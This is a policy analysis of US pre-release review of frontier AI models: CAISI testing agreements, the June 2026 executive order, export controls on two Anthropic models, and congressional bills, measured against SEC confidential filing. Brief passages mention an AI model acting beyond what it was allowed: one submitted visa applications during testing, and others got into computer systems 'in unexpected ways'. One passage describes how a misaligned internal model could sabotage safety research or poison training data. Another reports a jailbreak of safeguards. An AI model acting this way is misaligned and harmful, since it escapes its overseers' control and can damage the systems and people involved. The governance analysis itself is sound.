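Unlike the EU's rules, the US arrangements include a period before release in which officials examine a new model in confidence. But no federal statute requires developers to take part, and they give the government access to the model rather than a written safety case.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The earliest of these arrangements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

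NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI evaluates models before and after release. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can be done in classified environments. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased. NIST gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many came early enough to affect a launch.

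The agreements support only "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can presumably launch a model without fixing what CAISI found.

CAISI also had little protection from the White House. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website about the three new agreements, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials meant this as a pause while agencies carried out a new executive order.

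Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House about the reports on June 26. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt and to explain why the White House had reportedly ousted Burns's successor, Chris Fall. The halt was either partial or temporary, because NIST now lists work on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the second released in mid-August. But anyone could already download those models, so reports on them don't show what CAISI finds when it tests an American model in confidence.

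### The order of June 2

President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order on May 21. He rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Politico published the draft the next day. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release (PPC Land, 2026), while some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise practically the same.

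The signed order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets out this procedure:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
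3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Government access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a framework setting out the details.

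The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public launch. The order does not limit how long partners may have the model before the public does, so a developer that followed every step could launch much more than 30 days after the government first got access.

Thirty days may be enough for one round of tests, but it leaves little time for the developer to fix a problem and the government to test again. The order doesn't ask for the developer's own evaluation results or provide for written comments or replies. An NSA tester might therefore find that a model can break into a bank's network but never learn why the developer thought the model was safe to release.

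Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be designated if its hacking ability were ordinary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST. The NSA is well placed to judge hacking tools and keep secrets, but it has much less practice explaining its decisions to the companies and members of the public they affect.

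The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order contains no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that do so may find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners themselves. The order also gives participating developers no legal rights. If the government kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue under the order, though it might have a claim under a separate agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step.

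### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clause against mandatory licensing limits only what agencies can do under that section of the order. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power to take two models off the market.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department acted under export control law, which can treat giving a foreigner inside the United States access to technology as an export. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

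Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply immediately. It wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. This account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake, and the government never published its evidence for comparison. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the concerns had come from NSA reviewers and Amazon executives.

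In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had worked with US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually. So the US officials involved knew the safeguards were imperfect, but nobody had settled in advance how bad a jailbreak would have to be to justify a recall.

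Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter dated June 30. Anthropic restored access the next day, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, so customers were without the models for nineteen days.

Anthropic got neither the notice nor the opportunity for a hearing that the SEC must give before issuing a stop order. The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, suggested that the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

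### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages. For two weeks, only approved organizations could use it (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The government worked closely with OpenAI before the model's debut on July 9, and Google let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it later that month (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

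De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks developers cooperated because resisting would probably have hurt them more than complying. This is a guess about their motives, but a plausible one, since the government had just shut down a competitor's best models. She also notes that nobody outside the process knew when the review period for GPT-5.6 had started, what would have justified extending it, or what would have happened when it ended. About 100 organizations had early access, and the government hadn't published the criteria for choosing them.

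The framework was supposed to answer questions like these. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold classified, but not the framework. Asked about this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That gives little reason for withholding the framework. When Axios followed up for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the White House declined to comment.

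On August 4 officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies were also at the meeting, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a Semafor report that the White House generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. Open-source developers have a particular need to know the rules, because they publish their models for anyone to download and can't recall one if the government objects after release.

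Twenty-eight groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but they wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process operates. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture their regulator. They also wanted Congress to have it while drafting its own AI bills. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected more bluntly to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

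De Mooy's proposal shows how the government could publish rules without revealing its tests. She writes that export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that bring a model under review but keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the length of the review or the terms of nondisclosure.

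The SEC makes roughly the same distinction. It does not disclose how it selects filings for review, but any company can read Form S-1 and the rules on confidential drafts before deciding whether to sell shares. Under the White House's framework, even the equivalent of those rules is private, so a startup considering training a large model cannot find out what the review would require unless the government chooses to tell it.

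### The dispute over British testing

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading developers' models before release for several years, also on a voluntary basis. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

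Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It announced that only certain US organizations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters, in a story carried by the Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), added that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

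The dispute matters for the design of a confidential review because a second government's testers are among the few people who could notice the first government's mistakes. When the institute sees a model only after American testers have finished, it has less time to find what they missed. An American statute could settle this by allowing developers to give allied governments the same material at the same time. Without such a statute, the rule changed twice in about a month, and outsiders learned of both changes from newspapers.

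### The White House Accord and Jay Clayton's task force

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta signed, although it had refused to sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code. The terms are voluntary and concern internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the launch Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

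Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who headed the SEC when it opened confidential review to larger companies in 2017. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

In its first action, on October 9, the task force told developers to report any rogue behavior by their models and correct it immediately. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said this was prompted by an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The instruction covers models before release, where the EU's authority is in doubt. But it is unclear what the task force could do to a company that failed to report.

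On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The June order's benchmark covers only the first of these.

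The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies and agreed on these dates:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
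| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures of this kind in July.

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to have a model audited before launch or to show the government what the auditor found. The auditors could still be useful in a later filing system, because a regulator could ask them to vouch for parts of a safety case.

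Clayton's experience at the SEC may make the task force more receptive to confidential filing. But the SEC started from a much stronger position, because companies already had to register their share sales and it only had to offer privacy for the early drafts. The task force would offer privacy to developers that have no federal duty to file anything.

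## Starting from a new statute: the proposals compared

Only Congress can make every American developer file with a federal regulator. Since 2025, members of Congress, developers and outside groups have suggested many ways to do this. In the SEC's draft registration process, a company submits a confidential draft and answers the staff's letters, and the whole exchange later becomes public. Judging by their published terms, several of the proposals include one or two of these steps, but none copies the whole process.

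### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed of the bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It has five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill went to committee and apparently had not moved further by early December.

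It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive developers' reports. Larger companies would have more to do:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report on each new model |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Public framework, annual audit, confidential summaries of risk from internal use |
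| Very large | Same, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Assessment by an independent verifier at least every six months |

The report on a new model covers the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part. The developer must publish the report by the time it deploys the model. It may cut trade secrets and security details from the public version but must send the under secretary an uncut copy. The government would thus know more than the public, as it does during a confidential SEC review, but it might not get the extra information until launch day. The bill also doesn't require the under secretary to review these reports.

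One clause does allow a confidential filing before the public launch. A developer that first deploys a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons can delay publishing the report until the wider release, provided the under secretary gets it by the start of the confidential deployment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, went to approved organizations two weeks before everyone else. If the bill had been law and the release had met its conditions, the under secretary could have read the report during those two weeks, before it was published.

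Two weeks is about half the time SEC staff usually need for a first comment letter, and the bill gives the under secretary no procedure for sending one. A developer could also avoid the early filing by launching to everybody at once. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so long private testing wouldn't trigger the report either.

Under the FRONTIER Act, confidential summaries of internal-use risk would be due at least every three months, which is similar to what California already requires. The Act would also require the under secretary to review every summary and agree to any different schedule.

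### The verifier's recommendations and the developer's reply

The nearest match to an SEC comment letter is an exchange between a very large developer and its independent verifier, a private organization with a federal license. The FRONTIER Act sets out these steps:

1. The verifier sends its assessment to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The assessment identifies failures and recommends corrections.
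2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
3. Within seven more days, the verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends the under secretary a report that summarizes the main findings and includes the verifier's opinion.

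Suppose the verifier finds that a developer kept safeguards on whenever it tested whether its models would help with biological weapons. The verifier recommends testing with the safeguards off. The developer answers that it will do so starting with its next model, and the verifier has a week to decide whether that is soon enough.

This is a reasonable pace, given that SpaceX took 13 days to answer the SEC's 56 comments. But SEC staff can send another letter if they aren't satisfied with the answer, and the company can't sell its shares in the meantime. The verifier gets one reply and gives one opinion, and the developer can keep selling its model throughout. If the opinion is unfavorable, the under secretary can order another assessment to check the corrections. The bill reserves emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks.

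The verifier also must answer a much harder question than SEC staff do. It must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's expected benefits. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Weighing benefits against risk is merit review, and two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a given speedup in medical research is worth a small chance of disaster.

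The exchange also doesn't have to happen before a launch. A developer could receive its assessment in January, release a new model in February, and hear nothing more until July. The verifier can choose to report more often. If it determines that a model's new abilities have invalidated an earlier favorable finding, it must report that within seven days, which starts a faster version of the same exchange. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment when risks change significantly. A determined official could probably use this power to have a model reviewed around the time of a major release, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for the result.

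The developer must publish a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days of receiving it. The bill doesn't require the developer to publish its reply or the verifier's final opinion. Readers might therefore learn that the verifier wanted new biological tests without finding out whether the developer ran them. The SEC releases both sides of its correspondence, which is much more useful for judging how a company responded.

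### Quarterly and four-day reports

On August 10, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that borrows more openly from the SEC. It adapts two forms that public companies file: the 10-Q, a quarterly report, and the 8-K, which announces an important event, usually within four business days. Developers would report quarterly on how far they have automated their own AI research, and would file another report within four business days of discovering a material change.

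These reports would center on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used by AI systems working autonomously and the share of their output that a human examines. A developer's own estimates, such as how many researchers' work the AI is doing, could only supplement these figures. If a company started using a new model internally and the amount of autonomous research there doubled within weeks, the regulator would hear about it soon after the company noticed, possibly months before the model's public launch.

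The group singles out research automation partly because it could speed up progress in every other area of risk. If models improve faster than the government revises its safety standards, the standards become outdated.

Unlike the SEC's forms, which are public, the blueprint's would be confidential. Developers would have to publish summaries for only one of the four categories, safety, evaluation and oversight. The filings also describe a company's research as a whole, so a new model wouldn't get a separate filing. Its test results would come out in a system card on release, much as they do now.

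The blueprint has no comment letters, but it would give officials much closer contact with developers than SEC staff have with companies. Federal teams would test the models, and a separate oversight team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, would examine safety practices. If there was a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would be expected to halt further development or deployment until it was resolved. Of these proposals, this comes closest to the SEC staff's power to keep a company waiting. It is also a heavier burden, because it could stop work on the model as well as its sale, and the blueprint sets no time limit for resolving disputes.

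In October, DiMolfetta (2026) covered the group's plan in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. At the time, Jay Clayton's task force was working on the government's relationship with developers.

### Using the SEC itself

Bloomberg has reported a plan for an AI regulator under the SEC, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the SEC oversees it.

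FINRA already reviews many IPOs at the same time as the SEC. The underwriters send it the offering documents confidentially and can't go ahead until FINRA has no objections to their fees and other terms. This is merit review, but it covers only whether the underwriters' deal with the company is fair. An AI body could have a similarly limited job, such as deciding whether a developer has run every test the rules require, without ruling on whether the model is safe enough.

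Fees from the industry might allow such a body to offer better salaries than a government agency can. But there are only about five leading American developers, so each might pay about a fifth of the budget, which would make it hard for the body to stand up to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let private verifiers help with examinations, but as contractors under government supervision, with no power to make rules. Their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from any one developer.

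Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, proposed using the SEC's existing public reports instead, drawing on its cybersecurity rules. A public company that suffers a cyberattack must disclose it within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The SEC could start without a new statute by issuing guidance on which AI incidents are material. This approach would now cover Anthropic and SpaceX, which both went public in 2026. But an incident can be dangerous without being material. If a model gave someone useful advice about a pathogen, its developer might lose no money until the person acted on it. A public report detailed enough to warn everyone else could also show other people what the model can do.

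### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules. OpenAI's plan, published on June 2, 2026, is the most relevant to pre-launch review. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines that plan clause by clause.

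OpenAI wants Congress to require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would test both the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would still decide whether to launch, but it would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to the SEC's practice of releasing comment letters and replies.

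If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. The Securities Act's 20-day rule is a similar default, but companies routinely waive it, partly because their underwriters would object if they didn't. A developer has no underwriters, so it would have less reason to wait.

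Khan also notes that OpenAI would let developers decide what to cut from their public reports without anyone checking. The suggested remedy is for developers to file an uncut version confidentially with a regulator, which the FRONTIER Act would require.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan also warns that if this happens before the federal system is ready, neither will be working. The same warning applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would restrict state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports, apparently from the day it became law. But large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, and the verifiers' assessments might start much later, because the government would first have to license a verifier. A bill could avoid this gap by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

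Anthropic's position has moved toward stronger government powers. Its 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have required only public documents, with no confidential filing or government review. Developers would publish a system card at launch, with redactions where necessary, and would have 30 days to correct violations. By June 2026, according to Khan, Anthropic was proposing tests like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, a later draft bill from the company would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Those figures are close to the FRONTIER Act's.

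### Bills in the Senate

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed compulsory testing before deployment, as Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported. His Secure AI Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before launch and fine companies at least $100,000 a day for noncompliance, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). With the weights, the NSA could run its own tests without relying on the developer's account. It would also hold a copy of a company's most valuable asset, which thieves and foreign spies would want to steal. The NSA couldn't learn from the weights alone why the developer thinks the model is safe, so a written safety case would still be useful.

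On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so we can't tell from its failure how many senators would have supported the bill in an ordinary vote. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill.

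Other senators had been discussing a wider deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a narrower measure, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements. The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles to guide legislation and executive action on AI in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

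An older bill would give the testing to the Energy Department. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a compulsory program, starting within 90 days of enactment, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to committee in September 2025. A year later, its sponsors, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

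### The regimes side by side

Amending the FRONTIER Act is probably the shortest route to SEC-style review. Congress could require the full model report before every launch, let the under secretary's staff comment on it, and apply the verifier's timetable to the reply and the final opinion. If the staff took four weeks to send their first letter, as the SEC usually does, one full round would last seven weeks, about as long as SpaceX's filing stayed confidential. Congress could also adopt OpenAI's rule on publishing findings and responses to make the exchange public after launch.

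| Regime | Trigger | Content | Timing | Secrecy | Comments or tests | Power to stop | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC draft review | Planned share sale | Draft registration statement | Before public filing | Confidential at first | Several rounds of letters | Staff can delay; SEC can issue stop order | Drafts before sale, letters afterwards |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually 10^25 operations | Model Report | By launch; full version up to 15 business days later | Confidential | Office can ask questions and test | Can restrict or recall | Summary if needed |
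| California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Frameworks, model and incident reports | Model report by launch in California | Incident reports private in California | No comments; yearly audit in Illinois | Fines in California | Frameworks and edited model reports |
| China | Public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before public launch | Filing private | Tests of model's answers | Can refuse registration | Names of services |
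| South Korea | 10^26 operations | Results of risk management | No launch deadline | No duty to publish | None in Article 32 | None in Article 32 | None required |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Access to model | Before and after launch | Some testing classified | Government tests | None | Halted in June 2026, at least partly |
| June 2 order | Voluntary; NSA designates by cyber ability | Access to model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Nondisclosure rules; benchmark classified | Government tests | None under the order | None required |
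| White House Accord | Voluntary; six companies | Internal controls | Deadlines not tied to launches | Not specified | External auditor | None | Plan for controls |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies | Model reports, internal-use summaries, verifier's assessments | By launch; quarterly; every six months | Uncut versions for government | Verifier recommends, developer replies | Emergency orders | Edited reports and assessments |
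| Americans for Responsible Innovation (blueprint) | 10^26 operations and $100 million yearly training spend | Reports on research automation | Quarterly; within four business days of a change | Confidential | Government examines and tests | Emergency orders, with court review | Some summaries; system card at launch |
| OpenAI (blueprint) | Most capable models | CAISI evaluation | Before launch, with a deadline | Some testing classified | CAISI tests and recommends | None | Findings and developer's response |
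| Warner's July bill | Dangerous capabilities | Model weights | 21 days before launch | Weights go to NSA | Government tests | Daily fines | Public registry |

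## Deciding which models must be filed, and when

A company goes public once, and its registration statement describes that one sale. An AI model has no single date like this, because the developer trains it, lets its own staff use it, gives it to partners, releases it and then keeps changing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that models often change fastest inside the company. Customers want stable versions, but staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to other systems or turn it into several variants. If a law required a filing for "each new model" without defining "new", the developer would decide which models to file.

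### Which models to cover

Training compute is the usual trigger for filing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating it: multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second will perform about 10^26 operations if they run for 30 days at 40% of that speed. The developer has to reserve the chips before training starts, so it can make this estimate and notify a regulator before the model exists.

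Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024 although OpenAI had almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations to train it. Models of this kind do better with more inference compute, the computing power used to answer a question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold counts it.

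A compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds partly on the ground that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. That would mean more than 50 new filings a year. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill described earlier, would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it, which would be a problem if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations.

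A developer could also stay below the threshold on purpose, for example by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. It might use 5 × 10^26 operations on a large model, keep that model in-house, and release a small copy that took only 3 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines don't count the large model's compute, though they do count the compute a developer uses to generate private training data. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the legislature removed that clause in March 2026. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the large model's compute as well. That would stop developers from avoiding the threshold this way, but it might also cover small models that are far too weak to matter.

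A developer could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting the training. It could train two models separately and merge them, or stop just below the threshold and call the rest fine-tuning. The EU guidelines count the compute behind merged models, and the FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning, so neither method should work on paper. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect this kind of evasion.

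Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies like these change more slowly than their models, and legislators can track them more easily. A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and the attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act combines the figures of affiliated companies to prevent such splitting. However, its higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model and used it only internally could have almost no revenue, and would then not have to report on internal use.

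A spending threshold misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It also determines only which companies must file, not which of their models they must file.

Measured capability is closest to what the regulator cares about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests, so the category changes as the technology improves. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a duty triggered by dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. A developer could also test half-heartedly, for instance by giving the model one attempt at each task when a real attacker would make hundreds.

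A combination of spending, compute and test results would probably work best. The rule would cover companies based on their spending, regardless of revenue. These companies would have to run tests chosen by the regulator on all their leading models, so they couldn't avoid filing by not testing. They would file every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any smaller model whose test results were less than a year behind the best. This would cover strong distilled models but not weak ones. For smaller companies, the regulator could have the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission already does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests also using test results to adjust the compute threshold over time.

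### When the developer should file

At the start of training, the developer can only forecast what the model will do, so there is little to put in a filing, but a short notice is still worthwhile. EU developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and under the guidelines they should make their estimate before the main training run begins. The notice includes the estimate and how the developer calculated it. Kwon and Casper point out that without something like this, a regulator may have the power to demand documents about an internal model but no way of knowing that the model exists.

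The next possible moment for filing is the model's first internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot could not do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a misaligned or compromised model could use this access to manipulate safety research, put vulnerabilities into code, or poison the data that will train its successor. Thieves could also steal the model before its release. Anthropic's staff used the Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development, so a filing at release would have come after these risks had begun.

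Internal use often has no clear start date. A researcher tries an unfinished version, then a team adopts it, and a month later half the company depends on it. California's and New York's laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither defines the word. If every experiment counted as internal use, the duty to file would burden ordinary research.

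One solution is to define internal use by the work the model does. Charnock and colleagues list "privileged tasks", which include AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Kwon and Casper mention a more mechanical test, in which the duty applies once a model's total inference compute passes a set limit. This is harder for developers to evade, but it may not track risk well. A law could require a draft filing as soon as a model passes either test. The developer could keep using the model while the staff read the draft, so the regulator wouldn't prevent early accidents, but it would learn about the model months before the public did.

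First outside access is easier to date, but some outsiders get the model only to test it. If their access triggered a full filing, developers might invite fewer testers, so the FRONTIER Act's exemption for testers is sensible. Partners who use the model in their own business are different, because their mistakes can already affect other people.

General release has the clearest date and the most complete evidence, but it is the worst time to begin a review, especially of an open-source model, which nobody can withdraw once it is out.

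### Would a duty tied to release make things worse?

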